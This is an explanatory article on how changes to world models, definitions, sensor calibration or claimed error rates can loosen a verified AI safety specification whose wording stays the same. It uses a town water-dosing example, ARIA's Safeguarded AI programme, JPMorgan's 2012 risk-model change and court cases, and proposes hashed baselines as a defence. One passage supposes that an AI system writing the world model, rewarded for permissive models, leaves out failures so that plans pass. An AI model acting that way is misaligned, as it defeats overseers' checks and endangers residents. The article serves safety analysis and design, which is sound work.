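# How changes to the world model or definitions can loosen a verified AI safety specification

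## What a verified safety guarantee depends on

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical proof that it will stay within an agreed limit, or that its probability of breaking the limit is below a stated figure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The paper contrasts it with the usual practice of testing a system before release, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It cites the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, but whose safety precautions users bypassed within a day of its release.

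The proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, not to the world itself. The words used to state the limit, such as "harm", "resident" and "unsafe", get their meaning from that model and its accompanying definitions. Someone who changes the model or the definitions can therefore change what the AI system may do without changing the text that everyone agreed to. Sometimes the change is warranted because the old model was wrong, but at other times it permits conduct that the parties meant to forbid.

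In a hypothetical example, a town lets an AI system decide how much disinfectant to add to its drinking water. Too little leaves germs in the water, and too much harms the people who drink it. Those responsible for the supply have agreed on one sentence: the probability that any resident receives a harmful dose in 30 days shall not exceed 1 in 10,000.

### World model, specification and verifier

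The world model is the mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the town, it covers the dosing pump, the tanks, the pipes and the people at the taps. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI system then observes. The set holds a single distribution where the modellers know the odds, but it can hold many where they don't, such as for how much water households will draw in a heatwave. When there are many, the verifier has to check the specification against each of them.

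The specification is the agreed formal statement of which effects are acceptable and with what probability. It should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which would ideally be set by collective deliberation under the paper's proposal. The specification is written as a function, ψ, that takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Without a world model, it can't assign a number to any policy.

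The verifier is the program that checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Weaker verifiers run tests, while a strong one produces an upper bound on the probability of failure, again relative to the model, and may also issue a proof certificate. This certificate is a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. The checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people who distrust the AI system, or each other, need to trust very little software.

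Some rules can be checked without a world model. "Never command the pump to run faster than a set rate" concerns only the AI system's outputs, so a verifier can check it against the software alone. The town's rule concerns what happens to people, so checking it also requires a model of the world outside the software. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) similarly argues that rules about inputs and outputs can define some useful properties, such as robustness to deliberately misleading inputs, but no physical kind of safety. Physical safety first requires a model of the environment, which then serves as the "root of trust" for the whole certification. Dalrymple concludes that teams of humans must audit that model.

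The proof therefore guarantees the bound only if the world behaves as the model describes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act in the physical world, likewise describes formal guarantees as precise but relative to a specification and a system model, and adds that people also make mistakes when writing the specification. Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. In the glossary of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), verification answers the question "did I build the system right?" and validation answers "did I build the right system?" A proof certificate answers only the first question, so if the meaning of "harmful" shifts, the system can pass verification again without anyone having asked the second.

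Even small errors in the world model can greatly weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each of the town's 30 days is one step and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any day, the guarantee falls to about 97 per cent. That allows a chance of failure about 300 times the 1 in 10,000 in the agreed sentence. To keep model error alone within 1 in 10,000 over the month, the daily chance of error would have to be about 1 in 300,000.

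The framework has two defences against a bad model. The first is to build the model cautiously, including every relevant effect that might occur and overstating the danger where the model cannot be exact. The second is a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions while the system runs, and hands control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. These defences do little about a change of definition. Raising the threshold for "harmful" does not change any prediction about the water, so the monitor cannot detect it.

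### From the agreed sentence to the sensor

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is stated in full in the town's sentence. Most of the rest of the sentence depends on material kept elsewhere, and the word "harmful" depends on it heavily.

The agreed text relies on a separate definition of "harmful", under which a dose is harmful if the water contains more than 4 milligrams of disinfectant per litre (mg/L). Nobody can measure the concentration in every glass of water over the next 30 days, least of all before the AI system has acted, so the world model has to compute it from the dosing rate, the flow, the mixing in the tanks and the rate at which disinfectant breaks down in the pipes. The figures for mixing and breakdown come from sensors and laboratory samples, and so depend on how people calibrated the instruments and where they chose to take the samples. What counts as "harmful" in practice therefore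 depends on the definition, the model and the instruments. Recalibrating a sensor can change the computed concentration, then the computed risk, and finally the verdict on a plan.

The term "resident" depends on a similar chain. Somebody must define who counts, and the model must represent those people in some form. Whether it can do so depends on its ontology, the kinds of things and properties it can represent. A model of only pipes and junctions has no residents until someone decides which junctions stand for them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to state and check, though the model loses some accuracy, so modellers have legitimate reasons for choosing one ontology over another.

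Dalrymple gives a worked specification of the same shape, with the same bound. Lightly simplified, it reads:

E[ ∃v : Harmed(v)(WorldModel(AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for everything uncertain about the situation and v for a person. The formula limits the probability that a person is harmed under the AI controller but would not have been if the AI system had done nothing. (The town's rule is simpler and omits this comparison.) "Harmed" and "WorldModel" are names whose contents are specified outside the formula, so an editor can replace the contents of either without changing the formula's text.

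The line between definition and model is not always clear. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses a causal model, a diagram of variables and the equations that link them. The model gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and includes a default utility, the level that counts as normal in the context. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. If the default is 0.6, an outcome that scores 0.5 can count as harm. If a modeller lowers the default to 0.4, that outcome no longer counts, but the edit looks like a change to one parameter of the model. The paper also allows a specification to use a learned predicate, a neural network that decides whether a term applies to a given state. The definition then consists of the network's weights, which nobody can read as they would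 read "above 4 mg/L".

### The permitted set

For the town, the AI system has proposed three dosing plans. With the current model and the 4 mg/L definition, the verifier computes these risks:

| Plan | Risk that any resident receives a harmful dose in 30 days, per 10,000 | Verdict at a limit of 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Permitted |
| B | 0.8 | Permitted |
| C | 6.0 | Forbidden |

Write S for the specification, M for the world model and D for the definitions: the formulas, thresholds, learned classifiers and measurements that give the specification's terms their meaning. The permitted set is then

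Perm(S, M, D) = all plans that pass the verifier under S, M and D.

At the baseline, Perm(S, M, D) contains A and B. The figures 0.2, 0.8 and 6.0 all come from M and D. S supplies the form of the question and the limit that the answers must meet.

The notation differs from that of Dalrymple and colleagues only in keeping the definitions separate. Their function ψ includes the definitions, so its only inputs are a policy and a world model. The difference is mathematically slight, but it matters to anyone guarding an agreement, because the people who wrote the sentence and the people who maintain the 4 mg/L threshold may work in different organisations and keep their work in different files. The notation omits the verifier only because the comparison holds it fixed. A better verifier may find proofs that an older one missed, which can enlarge the permitted set even if nothing else changes.

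A certificate covers one combination of S, M and D. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes certificates as arguments that a controller "composed with a world model" satisfies its specification. If the model changes, the old certificate no longer applies, and the operator must obtain a new one. This requirement catches plans that are too risky under the new model, but it doesn't protect against a previously forbidden plan that a more permissive model allows, because the verifier will issue a valid certificate for it.

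### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this line of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its founding thesis in February 2024. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. He hoped that a successful demonstration would produce a worldwide scientific consensus, and that the main AI developers would then find it in their interest to use the most capable systems only with quantitative guarantees of this kind. By his modelling, this required the method to arrive in under 15 years and to deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

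ARIA changed its plan in two steps. It had meant to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought most of the necessary abilities would arrive without such a team. In a new thesis in May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, Ammann moved the £18 million earmarked for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

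ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* work now begins with cybersecurity and runs to the end of 2027. On its page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Ammann's list of example domains includes water and wastewater operations, medical devices and aircraft.

The change of plan has made the contents of M and D more important. AI systems can now search for proofs on a scale that human teams could not, and a small checker can confirm the results. People still have to get the statement being proved and its starting assumptions right. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she names these as the artefacts that humans most need to understand and audit.

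### What an amendment procedure leaves open

Parties that depend on the same specification usually want a say in any change to it. An amendment procedure is the agreed process for making such changes, including votes, notice periods and reviews. It normally applies to S, and the division of work in Safeguarded AI shows why. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited social scientists and lawyers to propose ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. Domain experts were to build the world models. A diagram in Dalrymple's thesis splits the work similarly, with changes to the specification coming from collective deliberation and changes to the model coming from trusted expert users, scientific papers and data.

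The division makes sense. The people who bear a risk should decide how much of it the town accepts, but the rate at which disinfectant breaks down in iron pipes shouldn't be decided by vote. Models also need frequent correction. If every update from new sensor readings had to wait for a notice period and a ballot, the verifier would keep approving plans for months using a description of the pipes that the engineers already knew was false, and some of those plans might be dangerous.

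The set of permitted plans depends on the approved sentence, the definitions of its terms and the world model, so locking only one of them does not fix the set. Suppose the town's engineers revise the model and plan C's computed risk falls from 6.0 to below 1 per 10,000, or a technical committee raises the threshold for "harmful" far enough to have the same effect. Plan C then becomes permitted, even though the sentence the parties approved has not changed. Dalrymple's design puts model and specification changes into the same version-control system, where humans review them all. But a reviewer of a model change will ask whether it describes the pipes better, and nothing in the job requires them to ask whether the parties would accept the plans it lets through. Stakeholders also decide whether a new system may go into service, which would expose a permissive model at the outset, but an update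 to a running system need not count as a new deployment.

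## Ways a change can loosen a specification whose text stays the same

A change loosens a specification if it adds a plan to the permitted set. Plan C has a computed risk of 6.0 per 10,000, six times the limit, but any one of the four edits below would make it permitted.

| Edit | Part that changes | Plan C's computed risk per 10,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 6.0 | Forbidden |
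| Raise the threshold for "harmful" from 4 to 5 mg/L | Definitions | 0.9 | Permitted |
| Exclude people on private branch pipes from "resident" | Definitions | 0.7 | Permitted |
| Delete the stuck-valve failure | World model | 0.5 | Permitted |
| Track only daily average concentrations | World model (its ontology) | 0.1 | Permitted |

After each edit the verifier works as it should, and plan C still puts the same amount of disinfectant into the same pipes.

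### Changing a definition

Events in which the highest dose lies between 4 and 5 mg/L account for 5.1 of plan C's computed risk of 6.0. Raising the threshold for "harmful" to 5 mg/L excludes those events and leaves 0.9. Toxicologists may have good evidence for the higher threshold, which would make the edit a correction, but the set of permitted plans still grows. A reviewer can at least tell without running the verifier that this edit cannot tighten the specification. A higher threshold can only remove events from the harmful list, so every plan's computed risk falls or stays the same, and no plan that passed before can now fail.

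The edit to "resident" is harder to judge from its effect on the number. A private branch pipe belongs to a landowner and carries water from the main to a few homes. The water company may have no sensors on such pipes, and its legal duty may end at the property boundary, so someone tidying the definitions could reasonably limit "resident" to people whom the company supplies directly. Plan C's risk then falls to 0.7, because the other 5.3 comes from events that harm only people on private branches.

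The two edits give similar results, 0.9 and 0.7, but they affect people very differently. With the threshold at 5 mg/L, the rule still protects everyone in the town against doses above 5. The other edit removes the rule's protection entirely for people on private branches. The verifier would then pass a plan certain to overdose all of them, as long as the rest of the town stayed within the limit.

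Some definitions can't be written as a threshold. Whether a dose harms someone may depend on its strength, its duration and the person's age and health, and doctors may disagree about borderline cases. For concepts like this, a specification may need a learned predicate. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification captures everything humans might want. Specifications with learned predicates are at level 4, where people write the top-level logic and neural networks connect some of its terms to physical states.

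Suppose the town trains such a network on doctors' judgements and later retrains it on more cases. Retraining shifts a great many weights slightly, instead of changing one figure in a file from 4 to 5, and the boundary between "harmful" and "not harmful" moves in places that nobody chose. A test of average accuracy may not reveal this. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 test cases concern short, strong doses to infants, and the old network classified all 20 correctly. The new network can get all of them wrong and still score higher if it corrects 21 mistakes elsewhere. If an AI system then searches through thousands of dosing plans for a cheap one that passes, it may well choose one that gives infants short, strong doses, because the new network no longer classifies such plans as harmful.

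### Leaving something out of the world model

The town's dosing valve can stick open and send over-strength water into the main until somebody closes it. This failure contributes 5.5 of plan C's total of 6.0. An engineer might delete this failure from the model because the company has bought a more reliable valve, or because the verifier takes too long to run with it included. In both cases, the deletion lowers plan C's total to 0.5.

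The verifier can't detect the omission, because its only information about possible failures comes from the model. The people who write and audit the model have to notice that a relevant failure is missing. Operating data won't soon show whether the engineer was right to delete the failure from the model, either. A chance of 5.5 in 10,000 per month is about one such accident in 150 years of running plan C, so a few years without one would be expected either way.

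A modeller can get the same effect without touching any probability. Where nobody knows the odds, as with households' demand for water, the model lists several possible behaviours. The town's list might include a night on which hardly anyone draws water, so that a pump running at a fixed rate makes the water much stronger than usual. The verifier takes the worst case:

risk of a plan = the highest probability of a harmful dose under any behaviour on the list.

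Removing an item from a list can never raise the list's maximum, so removing the quiet night lowers the computed risk of some plans and leaves the rest unchanged. Like the higher threshold, this edit can only loosen the specification.

A model that tracks only daily averages misses short peaks in concentration, even though it keeps every failure and behaviour. The valve still sticks and the over-strength water still flows, but if the water at a tap holds 4.8 mg/L for one hour and 1 mg/L for the other 23, the model can represent only the day's average of about 1.2 mg/L. Plan C's calculated risk falls to 0.1, because nearly all of the risk comes from peaks shorter than a day. The modeller may make this change for speed, since 30 daily steps take far less computing than 720 hourly ones.

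Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. The town's rule can still be expressed after the change, but it means something different. "More than 4 milligrams per litre" used to mean at any hour, and now means on average over a day. The parties never chose between these meanings because the hourly model didn't require them to. Replacing the whole ontology raises the same problem for every term at once.

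The four edits in the table remove 5.1, 5.3, 5.5 and 5.9 from a total of 6.0, so they must largely remove the same events. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the four amounts minus three times the total, or 21.8 − 18.0 = 3.8. At least 3.8 of plan C's 6.0 therefore comes from accidents in which the valve sticks and, for part of a day, only people on private branches receive doses of between 4 and 5 mg/L. A toxicologist, a lawyer, a valve engineer and a programmer could each remove these accidents from the calculation without knowing what the others had done. Undoing one edit would not restore them while any of the others remained. Once the higher threshold has reduced plan C's risk to 0.9, a reviewer who tests the deletion of the stuck valve against that version will see the risk fall by at most 0.9, compared with 5.5 against the baseline.

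### Changing a measurement or an error estimate

If a technician recalibrates all the town's sensors to read 10 per cent lower, water that contains 4.4 mg/L gives a reading of 3.96 and counts as safe. This raises the effective threshold from 4 to about 4.44 mg/L, although the figure in the definition is still 4.

Recalibration also affects homes that have no sensor. Engineers estimate how fast disinfectant breaks down by comparing its concentration at the treatment works with its concentration at the far end of the network. If recalibration makes only the far-end sensors read lower, the disinfectant seems to break down faster, and the model computes lower doses for the homes along the way. The AI system may then propose adding more disinfectant to make up for a loss that isn't happening, which would raise the real doses even though the computed ones had fallen. If the old calibration was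 the faulty one, however, the new readings bring the computed doses closer to the real ones.

The world model's claimed error per step, ε, is a further number that someone can change. Over 1,000 steps, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ gives:

| Claimed error per step, ε | (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.905 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.990 |

If the parties require a guarantee of at least 95 per cent after allowing for model error, the system fails at the higher ε and passes at the lower one. Everything else can stay the same, including the pipes, the plan and every equation in the model. For small ε, the allowance for model error is about n × ε, so claiming an ε one-tenth as large cuts the allowance to about a tenth, here from 9.5 to 1.0 per cent.

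The bound holds only if ε is an upper limit, and small values of ε require a lot of evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model errs less than once in 10,000 steps, an operator needs a run of about 30,000 steps without an error, assuming that the steps are independent and that someone would notice an error. Showing that it errs less than once in 100,000 steps takes a run of about 300,000. At one step per hour, these runs would last more than 3 years and about 34 years. A modeller who changes ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 should therefore have about ten times as much evidence. A learned model's own estimate of its error is a poor substitute for this evidence because many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out.

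### Deliberate changes, mistakes and drift

People in several jobs can make these changes, whether or not they want to loosen the specification. A developer who sells the dosing system has a commercial reason to want more plans to pass, and usually controls the ontology and the retraining of learned predicates. An operator wants cheaper or more convenient plans, and controls the sensors and the record of which equipment can fail. If the operator wants plan C, asking the other parties to accept a risk of 6.0 per 10,000 is slow and will probably fail, while editing a threshold may take an afternoon. Domain experts, such as toxicologists and hydraulic engineers, supply the thresholds and error estimates, and a client can choose its experts.

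An AI system can also write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having large language models do most of this work by writing world models as probabilistic programs, which people can read. An AI system that writes the model can make any of the changes described above, including several in one revision. If its developers reward it for models that let useful plans pass verification, it can earn the reward by leaving out a possible failure. The resulting model would be equally permissive whether or not the system intended to deceive anyone.

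Many loosening changes are honest mistakes. An engineer who replaces the old valve's entry in the model with the new valve's may forget to carry over the ways the old one could fail. A toxicologist may give 5 mg/L as the safe level for adults, and an editor may copy the figure into a definition that also covers infants. When an AI system translates the model from one programming language to another, it can drop a rarely used branch, and rare failures tend to be in those branches. Mistakes can also tighten a specification, but people usually notice those sooner, because someone's plan fails verification and they ask why.

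The same asymmetry helps to produce drift, a loosening that nobody chose. If engineers look for faults in the model mainly when it blocks a plan they want, they will find the errors that overstate risk and miss the ones that understate it. Even if every correction is right, the model becomes more permissive than an accurate one would be. Sensors can cause drift too. Suppose the operator replaces them once a year, and each new set reads 2 per cent lower than the last, well within tolerance. After 12 years, water that reads 4 mg/L contains about 5.1, and the town has in effect raised its threshold to above 5. Drift could be much faster with learned world models. Dalrymple and colleagues describe models that go on training while the AI system runs, so M could change every day while the definitions and the specification stayed fixed.

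### JPMorgan's new risk model

A bank's limit on value at risk (VaR) is structured much like the town's rule. VaR is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day in ordinary markets, usually at 95 or 99 per cent confidence. The limit corresponds to the specification and the VaR model corresponds to the world model. The permitted set corresponds to the portfolios whose computed VaR stays under the limit. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed the model for an office that had just broken its limit.

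The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page staff report on the case in March 2013. Its chairman, Carl Levin, summarised the findings that May in a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013). The case concerned the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank did not need for other purposes. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, in effect bets on whether various companies could pay their debts.

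In late 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital regulators require a bank to hold. The traders estimated that doing this by selling positions would cost $400 million to $516 million. The office decided instead to buy other positions that it expected to offset the old ones. Between January and March 2012, the portfolio's face value grew from about $51 billion to about $157 billion.

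The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the bank as a whole had one of $125 million. According to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the CIO exceeded its limit for four days in a row in January, and its trades took the whole bank over the bank-wide limit too. On 23 January the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, to run until the end of the month. On 30 January the CIO adopted a new VaR model, and its measured risk dropped from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced the portfolio.

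Halving an office's measured risk has about the same effect on how much it can hold as doubling its limit. The 12 per cent increase in the bank-wide limit needed the chief executive's approval, whereas the new model needed the approval of the bank's Model Review Group, a technical team. Senior managers knew that the model was coming and that it would lower the CIO's risk figure, but nobody asked them to approve a doubling of the limit. European rules now require banks to get a supervisor's permission for larger changes to such models.

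A quantitative analyst in the CIO had developed the model. He had never built a VaR model before, and he worked for the managers whose trading it would constrain. Staff in the office thought the old model overstated their risk and pressed the Model Review Group for a quick decision. The group found problems with how the new model operated. It approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would fix them later, but the CIO never finished doing so.

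The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula, meant to express the change in a rate as a proportion, divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8 per cent, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5 per cent. Smaller changes imply lower volatility and therefore a lower VaR. It is hard to say how much of the fall to $66 million came from this error and how much from the design the group had meant to approve. The office wanted a lower figure and believed one was justified, but nobody intended the faulty formula. Levin's letter takes a harsher view and lists among its findings that people manipulated some risk and capital models to understate the bank's risk.

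The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received notice of the breaches and the new model but did not look into them at the time. In his letter, Levin asked regulators to limit banks' discretion over their risk models and promote standardised ones. He also questioned whether a bank should be free to use one set of VaR models for its regulators and another for managing risk or reporting to investors.

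Another JPMorgan model gave the opposite result. The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in highly stressed markets, at 99 per cent confidence. At the end of February 2012 it put the CIO's possible loss at $6.3 billion, up more than 300 per cent in less than seven weeks. A senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". The bank's head of quantitative research defended it and attributed the rise to $33 billion of new derivatives. But the bank didn't use this measure to manage risk day to day, and the traders made some of their largest purchases in the second half of March.

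Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. By the end of that month the portfolio had lost $719 million, according to the bank's internal figures. The bank later corrected the loss to more than $1.4 billion because the traders had overvalued their positions. By December the losses had passed $6.2 billion. At the Senate hearing, the risk manager who had dismissed the $6.3 billion estimate testified that it had turned out to be accurate.

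The bank published its first-quarter results in April without mentioning the new model, and gave the CIO's average VaR as $67 million. It then found that staff had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one. On 10 May it restated the average as $129 million and disclosed the change, along with initial losses of about $2 billion. When regulators asked why it had not told investors sooner, the bank replied that it had no duty to do so before May. Its finance chief, Douglas Braunstein, wrote in December 2012 that the bank had made only an "interim change" and reversed it before filing its quarterly report, so there had been "no model change" as the disclosure rules meant the term, according to Bloomberg's account of his letter, which the advocacy group Better Markets reproduces.

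Braunstein's argument depends on comparing the end of 2011 with the May filing. The bank used the same model on both dates, so the comparison shows no difference, although the traders built up most of the portfolio in between. A water company could likewise claim that nothing had changed if it raised the threshold for "harmful" on Monday, ran plan C all week and restored the threshold on Friday.

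The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was not satisfied with the bank's disclosures. In July 2012 its staff had already asked how the bank concluded that its controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of 2011 (SEC, 2012). They told the bank to say more about its risk models in future, and sent further questions in November and February. Fox Business' *JPMorgan risk disclosures fell short for regulators* reported that the staff closed their review on 27 February 2013 without ruling out action.

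By then the bank had changed the model again. In a letter to the SEC, JPMorgan Chase (2013) stated that a new VaR model for the same portfolio had lowered the bank's average total VaR by $22 million over the second half of 2012. This time the Model Review Group approved the model before anyone used it, and the bank published the size of the effect. The bank said the new model represented the portfolio's risks more directly because it used data on the credit indices themselves, whereas the previous model had built them up from individual companies. But the bank did not recalculate earlier periods with the new model, so its published figures for early and late 2012 come from different models. Early in 2013 it adopted another model, which changed the figures very little and was at least the fourth since January 2012, by the count in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale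 loss*.

Not everyone regards the January model as the main cause of the losses. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed poor judgement, execution and escalation in the CIO, and scrutiny that had not kept up with the portfolio. The bank had an interest in blaming one office, but other evidence supports its account. The plan to buy offsetting positions came from the order to cut risk-weighted assets, and the CIO was already breaching its limit under the old model. According to the teaching case, traders and managers also disregarded several other risk limits and measures in the same quarter.

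The new model loosened the limit. Under the old model, the CIO's average VaR for the quarter was $129 million, over its limit of $95 million. The new model reduced the reported average to $67 million. It is much less certain that an accurate figure would have stopped the traders, because the CIO breached its various risk limits more than 330 times from January to April 2012.

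## Recording and fixing everything the specification refers to

JPMorgan's finance chief could argue that there had been "no model change" because the bank was using the same model on both dates he compared. A dated record of every version in use would have ruled out that argument. For a safety specification, such a record starts from the ratified baseline, meaning the exact versions of the specification, world model and definitions that the parties last approved together. Before approving a baseline, the parties need a list of everything the specification refers to.

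### The dependency list

To draw up the list, someone takes each term of the specification, writes down what decides whether it applies, and then asks what decides that. In the town's sentence, whether "harmful" applies depends on the 4 mg/L threshold, the pipe model and the sensors, and the sensor readings depend on the bottle of reference solution that a technician uses to calibrate the sensors. The person stops on reaching something the parties simply chose, such as the limit of 1 in 10,000, or something that could change without affecting the verdict on any plan.

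Ordinary words also need recorded, fixed definitions. Suppose the "30 days" are defined to restart whenever the operator adopts a new plan. A plan could then carry nearly all its permitted risk on its first day. An operator who switched plans every morning could expose residents to almost 30 times the agreed risk in a month, even though every plan had passed verification.

The verifier belongs on the list too, along with its settings, since the same version may pass more plans if it has ten hours to search instead of one. The town's list might look like this:

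| Item | What it settles | Type of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the specification | The limit and the period | Fixed |
| Definition of "harmful" | More than 4 mg/L at any hour | Fixed |
| Rule for who is a resident | Whether private branch pipes count | Fixed |
| Register of occupied homes | Which taps the rule covers today | Floating |
| Pipe model, with its failures and demand patterns | Doses and their probabilities | Fixed |
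| Breakdown rate | How much disinfectant reaches each tap | Floating within approved bounds |
| Sensors | The readings behind the breakdown rate | Fixed sites and calibration procedure |
| Verifier, its axioms and settings | What counts as a proof | Fixed |

If the town used a learned predicate for "harmful", the list would also have to include the network's weights and the software that runs it, because together they determine the verdicts. The training cases, the doctors' labels and the instructions the doctors followed also matter if anyone retrains the network.

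One term may also have several copies. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that an AI system's perception models, simulators, monitors and safety documents may each encode a different interpretation of acceptable risk. An installer may have typed 4 mg/L directly into the town's alarm system years ago. The list should record each copy, or the alarm will keep using the old value after the definition changes.

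### Fixed and floating references

A specification can refer to an item through a fixed reference, which points to one exact version, or a floating reference, which points to whatever version is current. With a floating reference, whoever maintains the item can change what the specification means.

A cryptographic hash can identify a fixed version. It is a short string computed from the contents of a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing the threshold from 4 to 5 would give a completely different string. The parties can hash each item and then hash the list of results:

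baseline hash = H( H(S), H(M), H(D), H(V), H(R) )

H is the hash function, V is the verifier with its axioms and settings, and R is the records of sensors and procedures. Each party signs the resulting string. Anyone with the files can later recompute the string and check whether it matches the signed one.

A hash fixes the characters in a file, but those characters may include a floating reference. If the definitions file contains the line "use the latest national limit for disinfectant", its hash stays the same when the national limit changes. Every reference inside a fixed file must therefore also be fixed, or entered on the list as floating.

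The documents describing a sensor can be hashed, but the sensor itself can't. The calibration procedure can still limit drift. If each new set of sensors must agree within 2 per cent with an accurate reference solution, not just with the set it replaces, errors can't build up from year to year and the effective threshold never exceeds about 4.08 mg/L.

Some items the specification refers to should be allowed to change after ratification. A register of homes fixed at ratification would leave out a family that moves into a new house the following week, and the verifier would not count the doses they receive. Using the current register protects them, but it also lets a clerk delete every home on a street. The parties could let additions take effect at once and hold deletions for review, since adding a home can never lower the probability that some resident receives a harmful dose.

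Instead of fixing the breakdown rate itself, the parties can fix an update rule, which is a method, approved in advance, for changing the world model in response to new data. The town's rule might recompute the rate every week from laboratory samples and reject any result outside an agreed range. The baseline records the rule's text, and the rate can change as the rule allows.

### Laws that follow an outside standard

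Legislatures make the same choice when a statute borrows a standard from another body. They can name an edition, or adopt the standard "as amended from time to time". Pennsylvania took the second approach in 1996. Its workers' compensation law required doctors to rate an injured worker's impairment under "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association (AMA), a private organisation. Workers rated below 50 per cent could be moved from total to partial disability benefits, which lasted at most 500 weeks. The AMA replaced the Fourth Edition with a Fifth in 2001 and a Sixth in 2008, and each new edition changed the law without a vote by the legislature.

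A case in Kansas shows how much the edition can matter. A delivery driver's doctor rated his neck injury as a 6 per cent impairment under the Sixth Edition, 19 points lower than under an earlier edition, according to Business Insurance's *Kansas ruling declares part of comp reform package unconstitutional*. In Greenbaum's account, two physicians suggested that the Fourth Edition would probably have given him a 25 per cent rating and an award of $61,713.70. Medical testimony indicated that neither the surgery nor its outcomes had changed between the editions. The Kansas legislature had chosen the Sixth Edition itself, so the case shows the effect of a definition, not of outside control over it. The state's Supreme Court later read the statute as requiring a broader view of the medical evidence than the Sixth Edition alone.

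In Pennsylvania, a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz's knee injury at 10 per cent under the Sixth Edition. She challenged the floating reference, and the state's Supreme Court struck it down in June 2017. Writing for the majority in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (Derry Area School District)*, Wecht (2017) held that legislators may adopt an existing standard, but not later changes "sight unseen" without giving criteria to guide whoever makes them. The AMA could have written a formula under which nearly every worker reached 50 per cent, or almost none did. It could issue a new edition every ten years or every ten weeks, and did not have to hold hearings or explain its methods. Wecht had no reason to suspect that the AMA had acted unreasonably, but thought this irrelevant to whether it should hold such power.

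Protz's employer argued that the legislature had made a policy decision to use up-to-date medical knowledge. Wecht called this circular, because it would excuse any delegation a legislature chose to make. He also questioned whether the guide contained only medical knowledge, citing a legal scholar who found that impairment ratings rest largely on value judgements. The 4 mg/L threshold also involves a value judgement, because toxicologists can estimate what a dose does to people, but someone has to decide how much of that effect counts as harm.

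Baer (2017) defended floating references in his dissent in *Protz, M. v. WCAB (Derry SD)*. He argued that medical knowledge changes quickly, that legislators have neither the time nor the expertise to keep rewriting a rating system, and that an outdated edition makes ratings less accurate. He also warned that many other Pennsylvania statutes rely on outside standards in the same way, and he cited a 1996 decision in which New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a reference to the most recent edition of the same guide.

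Other courts have also divided. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the use of the guide in 2018 (Claims Journal, 2021). In *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency*, a Minnesota court upheld a state rule that incorporated California's vehicle-emission standards "as amended". But the South Dakota Supreme Court (1970) rejected a drug law that tied a prohibition to a constantly changing federal list. Many state courts forbid legislatures to incorporate future federal law at all, according to Rossi's *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law*.

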